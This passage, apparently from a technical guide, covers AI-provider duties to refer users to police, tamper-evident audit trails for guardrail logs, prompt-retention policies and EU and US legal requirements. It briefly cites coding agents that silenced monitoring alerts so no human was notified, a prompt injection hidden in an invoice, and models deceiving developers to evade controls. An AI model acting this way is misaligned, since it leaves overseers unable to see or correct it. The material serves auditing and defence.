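An operator may also have to decide whether to tell the police about a user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. In February 2026, the person behind the account carried out a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

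O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. At the time of the ban, OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that they had used a second account, even though it has a system for finding people who return after a ban. It then gave the second account to the police.

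The letter also describes a change in the threshold. Several months earlier, OpenAI had begun working with experts in mental health, behavior and policing to refine its criteria. The newer criteria allow that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account now, it would refer the account to the police.

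Detection worked in this case, and people reviewed the result. The response then depended on the threshold for taking the next step. Banning the account was also weak containment, because it did not make the owner any less dangerous, and OpenAI failed to link that person to the second account in time.

The best argument for a lower threshold for police reports is that a provider sees only part of the evidence. People who plan violence don't need to tell a chatbot where and when, so a lack of those details is poor evidence that they have no plan. The police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons that could make a worrying conversation much more significant than it is by itself, but only if somebody reports the conversation to them. A mistaken report may also lead only to a short conversation, which is a much smaller harm than the deaths a missed attack can cause.

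The first objection is the number of mistaken reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone.

| Threshold | Dangerous people referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 50% of dangerous accounts and 1% of others | 5 | 100 | 5% |
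| Lower: refers 90% of dangerous accounts and 10% of others | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

With the lower threshold, the police would receive reports on four more dangerous people and about 900 more people who would not have hurt anyone. Some would be novelists or people with violent thoughts they never intend to act on. A police visit can be frightening, and for someone in a mental health crisis it can be dangerous. The police would also have to look through about 1,000 reports to find nine dangerous people, and could suffer from the same fatigue as analysts with too many alerts.

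Privacy also matters for users who are never reported. If users expect ChatGPT to pass their worst thoughts to the police, some will stop discussing them there, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. O'Leary cites the privacy of the vast majority of users as a reason for caution, and calls referrals "complex, challenging decisions".

The balance between these arguments depends largely on what information the police can add. At the lower threshold, the odds that a referred person is dangerous are about 1 to 111. Suppose the police find that the person has a record of threats, and that such records are 50 times as common among dangerous people as among the others and independent of what the reviewers saw. The odds rise to 50 to 111, a probability of 31%, which would justify a serious investigation. If the police usually find nothing, or don't have time to look, the extra referrals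 help much less.

The outcome at Tumbler Ridge doesn't show where the threshold should be. People know about this account because its owner carried out a shooting, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who did nothing. O'Leary's letter doesn't state how many referrals there are or estimate how many are mistaken. OpenAI could learn more by giving reviewers a mix of old cases, without telling them the outcomes, and counting how many they would refer under each set of criteria.

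Dropping the requirement for a target, means and timing seems justified even without those numbers, because a dangerous person can easily leave such details out. Lowering the threshold further would need evidence about mistaken reports. Whenever a provider lowers its threshold, it should also recheck accounts it recently banned without a referral, which might have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

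Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people notify the police, following criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. A provider that follows this advice will have set its threshold for notifying the police before a difficult case arrives, and will have a record of why it did or didn't notify them. OpenAI has also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which would speed up a referral once someone has decided to make it.

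## Turning logs into an audit trail

Suppose the company behind the small-business assistant promises customers that an analyst will open every alert within 30 minutes. On the night of the fake bank email, the alert went out at 02:19 and the analyst opened it at 02:50, one minute late. Weeks later, a recipient who lost money asks to see the log. By then, someone at the company could have changed 02:19 to 02:21 to make it look as if the analyst had opened the alert on time.

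An operational log helps its owner run a system. The owner wants it to be accurate, so nobody worries much about who can edit it. An audit trail has to be credible to someone who doesn't trust the owner, such as a customer in a dispute, an insurer, a regulator, or the company's own directors if they suspect their staff. Both can contain the same guardrail firings, but an audit trail needs some properties that an operational log doesn't.

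### What an audit trail needs

A complete audit trail contains every event it should, in enough detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring coverage and detail separately. In its example, a log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor can't reconstruct what happened.

The order of events matters because an event's meaning can depend on what came before it. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. Clocks on different computers can differ, so each record should have a sequence number as well as a timestamp.

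Integrity means that nobody can change or remove a record without leaving evidence. The change may still succeed, so engineers call such a log tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof.

Attribution connects each event to the person or component responsible. If four administrators share one login, the trail can't show which of them turned off a guardrail. With agents, a request may pass from a user through several agents to a tool, and a log of only the last step doesn't record who started it. Identifying an account also doesn't always identify the person, because someone else may be using it, as happened when the fake bank email was sent from the florist's account.

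The operator also has to control who reads the trail and record each time someone does. Guardrail records can contain private messages, so if an employee looks up an acquaintance's blocked requests, there should be a record of it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests logging access to exported evidence as further events in the same trail.

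### A hash chain with three records

Because any change to a text changes its hash, hashes can protect a whole log if each record includes the hash of the record before it. Here is a shortened log from that night, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, request blocked | 0000 | 7a1c |
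| 2 | 02:19, request blocked, alert raised | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | 02:23, request allowed, sixty emails sent | e94b | 30d7 |

The company computes each record's hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash. If someone changes 02:19 to 02:21 in record 2, its hash becomes, say, 5f02. Record 3 still contains the old hash, e94b, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch. The mismatch shows where the problem is, but the auditor needs another copy to find out what record 2 originally contained.

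But anyone can compute a hash, so the person who edited record 2 can also put 5f02 into record 3, compute a new hash for record 3, and continue to the end of the log. A computer can do this for a whole day's records in seconds, and the altered chain will be consistent.

### Why an outsider must hold the newest hash

The newest hash depends on every record before it. If the company had sent 30d7 to an outside party at 02:24, that party could later show that the rewritten log ends in a different hash. The outside party doesn't need to see the records, and the hash reveals almost nothing about them. A customer's auditor or a commercial timestamping service could hold the hash, provided that nobody at the company can change its copy.

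The company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent a hash. If it sends one every midnight, its staff have almost 22 hours to alter the time of the 02:19 alert. Sending a hash every few minutes would leave them much less time to decide what to falsify.

A dishonest company could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the florist and the other to the bank. Each version would pass every check on its own. The florist and the bank would discover the difference only if they compared hashes, or if both checked against the same published hash. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found that most proposed systems depend on users comparing what they have seen, but that the few existing methods for this weren't ready for near-term use. They also criticized the assumption that users can blindly trust auditors to do their jobs.

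### An intruder on the logging machine

Much of the original work on secure logs dealt with a different threat, in which an attacker takes control of an honest owner's computer. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect the records the computer wrote before that happened.

The machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to add an authentication code to the first record. After each record, it hashes the current key to make the next one and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after record 500 finds only the key for record 501. Because the hash can't be reversed, the attacker can't recover earlier keys to forge codes for earlier records. The trusted computer can recreate every key from the first one and check the whole log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally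 defined this kind of protection, which researchers call forward integrity.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls everything it writes afterwards. The attacker can also delete old records, and the trusted computer will notice only when it next receives the log. The method is unnecessary if the two computers have a fast, reliable connection, because the machine can send each record away as it writes it. Most companies that run a cloud service have such a connection, so their easiest protection is to copy guardrail records immediately to storage that the service's own administrators can't change.

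The design also allows a company to limit which records an auditor can read. Each record has its own encryption key, which depends partly on the record's type. If the company stored guardrail verdicts and users' messages as different types, it could let an auditor read the verdicts but not the messages. The auditor could not alter the verdicts.

Anyone who holds the first secret key can forge records as well as check them, which is a problem if the company and its auditor distrust each other. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) shows how to separate creating a log from verifying it, so that outsiders can check records without being able to forge them.

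### Merkle trees

The bank may want proof that the 02:23 record is in the log, but the company has good reason not to hand over thousands of other customers' records. A Merkle tree lets the company prove the record is in the log without revealing the others.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. Their hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Finally, hashing C and G together gives H, the "tree head". A change to any record changes H.

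Suppose the company has already lodged H with an outside party, and the 02:23 email is the third record. The company gives the bank that record along with F and C. The bank then does three calculations:

1. It hashes the record to get D.
2. It hashes D and F together to get G.
3. It hashes C and G together to get H.

If the result matches the lodged H, the record was in the log when the company lodged H. The bank has seen one record and two hashes. With 100,000 records it would need only 17 hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. Someone could guess the contents of a short, predictable hidden record and check the guess against the record's hash, so the company should add a random value to each record before hashing it.

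Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, they assumed the owner of the log may be dishonest from the start. Their system can prove both that a record belongs to the log and that today's log still contains everything yesterday's did. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event belongs might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with their system.

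Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. The invented deployment receives a little over one request a second, so even if every request involved 21 checks, as the invoice request could, it would produce only about 24 records a second. They also describe a way to delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted, which is useful to an operator that can't keep users' messages forever.

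### What recent designs record

Three designs from 2026 apply these methods to language models. The design by Ojewale and colleagues covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its use. Software records events such as "GuardrailTriggered" and "ServingConfigChanged", and people add their decisions through a simple form. If someone grants an exception to a normal control, the record includes who allowed it, why, and under what limits. In the invented deployment, such a record could explain why the fraud trainers have an alert threshold of five firings instead of three. Without it, an auditor might suspect that the company had weakened its rules to please a customer.

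The team published a small library that writes a hash-chained file and reports the first record that doesn't match. They describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements. Because the operator keeps the file, the hash chain alone would reveal a careless edit but not a complete rewrite. The paper recommends signatures or outside timestamps for stronger protection.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, concentrate on individual actions by agents. Each record has eight parts:

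- the action that the model proposed
- the guardrails that checked it, their verdicts and the policy version
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool results that the agent had used
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if any

With these fields, an investigator could trace an unauthorized email back to the white text in the invoice. The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. It encrypts the content of each event under a separate key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But an auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

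In a simulated prompt injection, searching a plain log for one guardrail verdict returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching by field returned only the correct record. This is a good argument for separate fields, but it has little to do with hashes, because an ordinary log with the same fields would have worked equally well.

### Costs and tests

Nian and colleagues built Aegis, software that checks an agent's tool calls and signs a record of each one. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for the check and the logging together. The invoice request makes ten tool calls, so Aegis would add roughly 83 milliseconds to a task that already takes several seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

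Logging alone can add far less overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. One event in every hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software finished a batch and signed its hash, a step that an operator can run in the background.

They publish the hash of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. At the fees they assume, publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If the invented deployment recorded one event per request, it would publish a hash about every 86 seconds, at $2.30 a day on the low-cost network. It probably doesn't need a blockchain, though. The researchers note that a timestamping service may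 be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed to trust it, and the company could name one in its contracts.

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often each design noticed:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
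| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final record because no later record contained its hash. The rates in the top three rows apply only when the tamperer doesn't recompute the later hashes. A careful insider would recompute them and produce a log as consistent as those in the bottom row, where only the published hashes helped detect tampering.

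Nian and colleagues tested what an auditor can do when the log is missing. Each agent must be set up in advance to choose its words in a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can then look for the patterns in the final text and estimate which agent wrote each part. With four to six agents, the method credited 82% to 87% of tokens to the right one. In a harder test without any agent names, it scored only 22% to 24% at identifying agents, although other methods scored 4% or less. An auditor shouldn't blame a particular agent on evidence that weak. The method also recovers only who wrote the text, not whether a guardrail fired.

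*Auditable Agents* reports 617 findings from a security scan of six open-source agent projects, run to find out how far current software is from supporting an audit. This evidence is indirect because a project can have security flaws and still keep good logs. The count may also be too high. When a later version of the scanner examined another project, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. All the paper's experiments use the researchers' own tools, and the paper acknowledges that independent tests would strengthen its case.

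### What tamper evidence can't prove

Hashes protect only records that exist. If an agent reaches a tool by a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the log will omit the call but still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system doesn't guarantee a complete log. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

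An auditor can look for missing records by comparing the trail with a count that the operator doesn't control. Suppose the model provider bills the operator for 100,000 requests and the trail contains only 97,000. The operator then has to explain the other 3,000. An email service's delivery records could also confirm that the assistant sent sixty messages at 02:23, not six hundred.

The guardrail itself could also write one record when it starts a check and another when it finishes. Without the start record, an auditor who finds no verdict can't tell whether the guardrail crashed or never ran.

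A trail doesn't show that a verdict was right either. A hash chain would preserve the invented guardrail's false positives and its correct firings equally well. A trail also doesn't prove what caused an event. Ojewale and colleagues point out that even when events are recorded in the right order, people still have to work out why they happened.

Finally, a record can be complete and accurate without anyone reading it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a monitor had kept recording its findings after an agent silenced the alerts, so no human was notified. Operators should therefore record when an alert reaches someone and when that person opens it, and should notify a second person whenever anyone changes the list of recipients.

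### Questions an auditor can answer

Guardrail records can settle four basic questions, if the operator has kept the right fields:

| Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| Was the policy in force? | Policy version, whether it was enforced or in shadow, when it started and ended, who approved it, and whether the check completed |
| Did the guardrail fire? | Request ID, time, guardrail version, score, threshold, verdict and action taken |
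| Who was told? | Alert ID, the firings behind it, the version of the alert rule, the recipient, and the times of delivery and opening |
| What was done? | Each action, who took it and when, the account or tool affected, and the reason |

The example record in the section on logging has most of the fields needed to answer the first two questions. It has none for the others, because the guardrail fires before anyone has received an alert or responded. Alerts and responses need their own records, with IDs that link them to the firing.

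More data of other kinds can't replace a missing field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant records, an auditor can't decide whether the operator followed the rule. If the company logs the time of every alert but not the time when an analyst opens it, the company can't show whether it met its 30-minute promise, even with a million signed records.

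A company can find gaps in its audit trail before anyone complains by listing the promises it makes and using only the trail to check whether it kept each one last month. If it can't tell for some of them, it knows which fields to add.

Software can't reliably check some rules, even when no fields are missing from the log. It can easily compare two times or confirm that a person approved an email before the assistant sent it, but an auditor has to read an answer to decide whether it contained details that would identify a customer. The company may already have deleted that text to protect the customer's privacy.

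## Retention, privacy and legal duties

A monitor that links requests across days or accounts needs someone to store all of them, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. For the florist's account, that means storing the thief's four attempts at fraud on the night of the fake bank email, along with the clients' names, unpaid debts and funeral flower messages that the account contains on most other days. Thieves can steal stored prompts, courts can demand them, and curious employees can read them.

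Many businesses avoid part of this risk through zero data retention, under which a model provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention. Existing terms still applied to older models. The rule also covered customers who used the two models through another company's cloud. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS, requests to either model failed unless the customer had turned on data sharing with the provider.

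Anthropic wanted to detect espionage and data extortion campaigns as well as repeated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen credentials, since a thief who uses a company's key can send requests that seem ordinary when viewed individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts the same basic argument for examining requests together.

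The argument supports keeping prompts for some time, but it doesn't show that the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic claims to need only "a meaningful period of time". If an attacker needs three answers and asks for one every 16 days, a 30-day store would never hold all three requests. By the estimate in an earlier section, some campaigns to copy a model could take about nine weeks to detect. A longer period would catch attackers who spread their requests over more time, but it would expose every customer's data for longer.

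By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A person can review a conversation only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. A small group of approved reviewers does this work, and a log they can't alter records each time they open stored text. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A later Anthropic page, *Covered Models*, describes 30 days as a minimum.

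A provider can keep flagged text much longer than other text. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Its *How long do you store my data?* gives the same periods for consumers.

A "delete unless flagged" rule keeps harmless texts that the guardrail flagged by mistake, along with evidence of attacks. If a provider kept the text behind every firing in the invented deployment for two years, it would end up holding about 204,000 texts, about 146,000 of them harmless. Many of the harmless texts would come from people whose work resembles an attack, such as the fraud trainers. Anthropic's longer retention periods apply to policy violations, which may be a narrower group than all firings. Any operator with such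 a rule could reduce the problem by deleting flagged text as soon as a reviewer finds it harmless.

### Zero retention at OpenAI and Microsoft

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers with OpenAI's approval can choose zero data retention or "Modified Abuse Monitoring", both of which keep nearly all of the customer's text out of the logs. Zero data retention also overrides any request to save a response for later use.

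OpenAI still keeps some data from customers who have zero data retention. Some features, such as stored conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. After written notice, it can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. Under one replacement, "Safety Retention", OpenAI may store text that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

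A provider that can't review earlier requests has to rely more on judging each one as it arrives. OpenAI blocks individual requests that look like suspicious hacking activity when they come from zero-retention customers, in addition to the account-level limits it applies to everyone. A security company that chooses zero retention might therefore get more privacy but also more interruptions to its legitimate work.

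According to Microsoft's July 2025 documentation, Microsoft may by default have a language model review flagged prompts and outputs without storing them. If the model isn't confident enough, an authorized employee may read the text after a manager approves the request. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes human review. According to a Microsoft Tech Community post, Microsoft then stores no prompts or completions from that customer's subscription.

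Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review but doesn't estimate by how much. The loss of accuracy could be large for a guardrail like the hypothetical one, because 71% of its firings are false alarms that someone has to separate from the correct ones.

### What customers objected to

Anthropic expected its rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted by Axios. It also saw a risk to its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, published on a security vendor's site, Lutkus (2026) warned people in those fields to consider the rule before giving Fable 5 another sensitive document.

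Most of the large customers that Anthropic consulted accepted that stored prompts help detect attacks. According to Help Net Security, they objected to Anthropic storing and reading the prompts, not to review itself. A bank that adds a trusted data vendor has to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety.

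This is a strong objection, and Anthropic's access controls don't fully answer it. A log of every access can show afterwards that a reviewer opened a client's file, but a law firm may have a duty to prevent that access. The objection is much weaker against storage in general. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes organizations that promised investigators their logs, then said three days later that they couldn't find them. Records of connections to AI services have often disappeared before her team arrives. A business that insists on deleting everything can also be left without records after an attack on its own account.

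### Storage under the customer's control

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Metz reported in November, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that an early version was about to launch. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is misleading, because the customer must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, though it can store them in its own cloud and hold the encryption keys.

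Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, scans the stored text from time to time for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the text. Each scan takes 15 minutes, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back the scans look. These scans could help find a slow campaign, but they would probably come too late for the fake bank email, which went out four minutes after the account's third block.

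OpenAI previewed a similar system, "Private Safety Processing", two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system examines related requests together and sends the company only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The text stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds.

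| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud | The customer |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere after the answer, with exceptions | Nobody at OpenAI, except for flagged images |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's under the customer's key | The customer |
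| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if flagged | OpenAI reviewers |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Nowhere after the answer | Nobody at Microsoft |

Customer-held storage works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's key, the bank knows which employee should have been using it and has a strong reason to investigate. But if the customer is the attacker, it receives the alerts about its own activity. Anthropic or OpenAI can still suspend the account, but only without reading the text. Separate stores probably also make it harder to connect accounts at different companies, although attacks spread over several accounts were one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping data.

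False alarms are a problem for honest customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false alarms. Customers can appeal by sharing the relevant text, so a bank flagged by mistake might have to show OpenAI documents it wanted to keep private.

The customer also has to review flagged conversations, so it needs someone on duty if the software flags one at 2 a.m. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of producing evidence to the customer. He adds that OpenAI's system detects abuse but doesn't provide a record that a company could use to reconstruct an incident.

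Until its new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal applications. This weakens the case that 30-day storage is essential for every customer. However, Anthropic has vetted these organizations, its real-time classifiers still check their requests, and it can withdraw the option if someone misuses it. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks that Anthropic found only because it had stored prompts, which would be the best evidence for the original rule.

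### Keeping less

An operator can also reduce the conflict by storing less about each request. A sequential test needs only one running number per account, so the invented deployment could keep 5,000 numbers and no text. Those numbers could reveal an attacker who makes one attempt a week, long after a 30-day store would have deleted the first attempts. But an analyst who sees only a high number can't tell a thief from a fraud trainer, and the operator can't rescore old requests when it improves the guardrail.

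Scores aren't enough to group related requests, so monitors that do this also store embeddings, which can reveal much of the original text. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that software can't detect behavior over time unless it stores some information, and the same is true of all these designs.

Pseudonymous IDs don't hide names in the logged text. A payment reminder that ends with a florist's name, address and phone number still identifies the florist.

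With customer-held keys, a provider stores encrypted text that it can read only by using the customer's key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud service records every operation Anthropic performs with the key, so the customer can compare that record with what Anthropic has told it. But a scanner must decrypt text before it can look for an attack, so the customer still has to trust the scanner.

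*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes reducing that trust with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware that hides data from the machine's owner even while software is working on it. Remote attestation lets the hardware prove which software is running. A customer could then check that the scanner sends out only a category and a severity. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A new version could send out more than the old one did, so somebody has to inspect every update, including urgent ones.

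### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The small-business assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only searches files and sends reminders, but it would be if the company sold it as a tool for ranking applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after release, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention guardrails, but a guardrail firing can point to a risk. For example, if a guardrail in a hiring system catches an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV, the company would struggle to justify a system that couldn't log the firing. The case for logging is weaker when a guardrail fires on an off-topic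 question.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (in the Act, the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. If guardrail records are part of the required logs, deleting them entirely after 30 days would break the rule. Article 12 doesn't require most high-risk systems to log the text of each request, so the company could delete the text after 30 days and keep the rest of the record for six months. It couldn't rely on a model provider with zero data retention to keep either.

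Article 73 requires a provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider.

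A block that prevents harm isn't a serious incident, so the company wouldn't have to report it under Article 73. If harm does follow, the firing may affect the reporting deadline. For example, if a guardrail raises an alert on Monday and nobody opens it until Friday, the authority and the company could disagree about which day the company became aware.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A guardrail firing alone does not trigger this duty either.

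The EU AI Act doesn't specify log fields for most systems. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to fill in these details, but it was still a draft in 2025, so an operator should check its current stage before writing it into a contract. Even once the standard is finished, following it won't give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and lists it in its Official Journal.

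### Data minimisation

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an operator to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. A firing record with a pseudonymous user ID is still personal data if the operator can look up the person behind the ID.

The GDPR recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but "we might need it someday" isn't a purpose that would justify storing every prompt for years. The company behind the small-business assistant could more easily defend a schedule that gives each kind of record its own period:

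- the text of requests for 30 days, to find attacks spread over several requests
- text connected to a confirmed incident until the case is closed
- firing records without text for six months, to investigate late complaints
- daily totals without user IDs for as long as they are useful as a baseline

The GDPR also requires the organization responsible for personal data to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the hidden instruction in the invoice had worked and the assistant had sent a customer's files to a stranger, that would have been a personal data breach. There would be no breach to report if the guardrail withheld the invoice and no data left, but the record of the block would still be useful. Wityak says in the interview with Help Net Security that regulators ask whether an organization's protective measures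 were appropriate to the risk, and a company can use its guardrail logs to show that its measures worked.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. It wouldn't apply to a company that only rents such a model. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

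Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. A blocked request for help with a weapon doesn't qualify. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A monitor firing could be the only sign of such deception, so a developer that ignored its monitoring logs might miss a reportable incident.

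New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. As under California's law, a guardrail firing is evidence that an incident may have happened and isn't reportable by itself. The shorter deadline leaves little time for triage. If an analyst needs two days to work out whether an alert is real, the developer should already have agreed who decides that an incident has occurred.

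Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits. To judge whether a developer's safeguards work in practice, an auditor needs routine records, including those of guardrail firings that led to no harm, because incident reports alone would provide little evidence.

US federal law on child sexual abuse material comes closest to requiring providers to report a guardrail firing. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it, even if a filter blocked the image and nobody else saw it. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. An unreviewed match may be a mistake, but once a reviewer confirms it, the provider must report it.

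| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep or report | When | Does a firing count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of relevant events | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, if it points to a risk |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The logs under their control | At least six months | If it is part of those logs |
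| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 10 or two for some incidents | No, only the harm |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Anyone responsible for personal data | No more data than the purpose requires | No longer than the purpose requires | Its record is subject to these limits |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Anyone responsible for personal data | Reports of personal data breaches | Within 72 hours | No, only a breach |
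| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No, but it may reveal a reportable deception |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not by itself |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online service providers | Reports of apparent material | As soon as reasonably possible | Yes, once the provider knows what it found |
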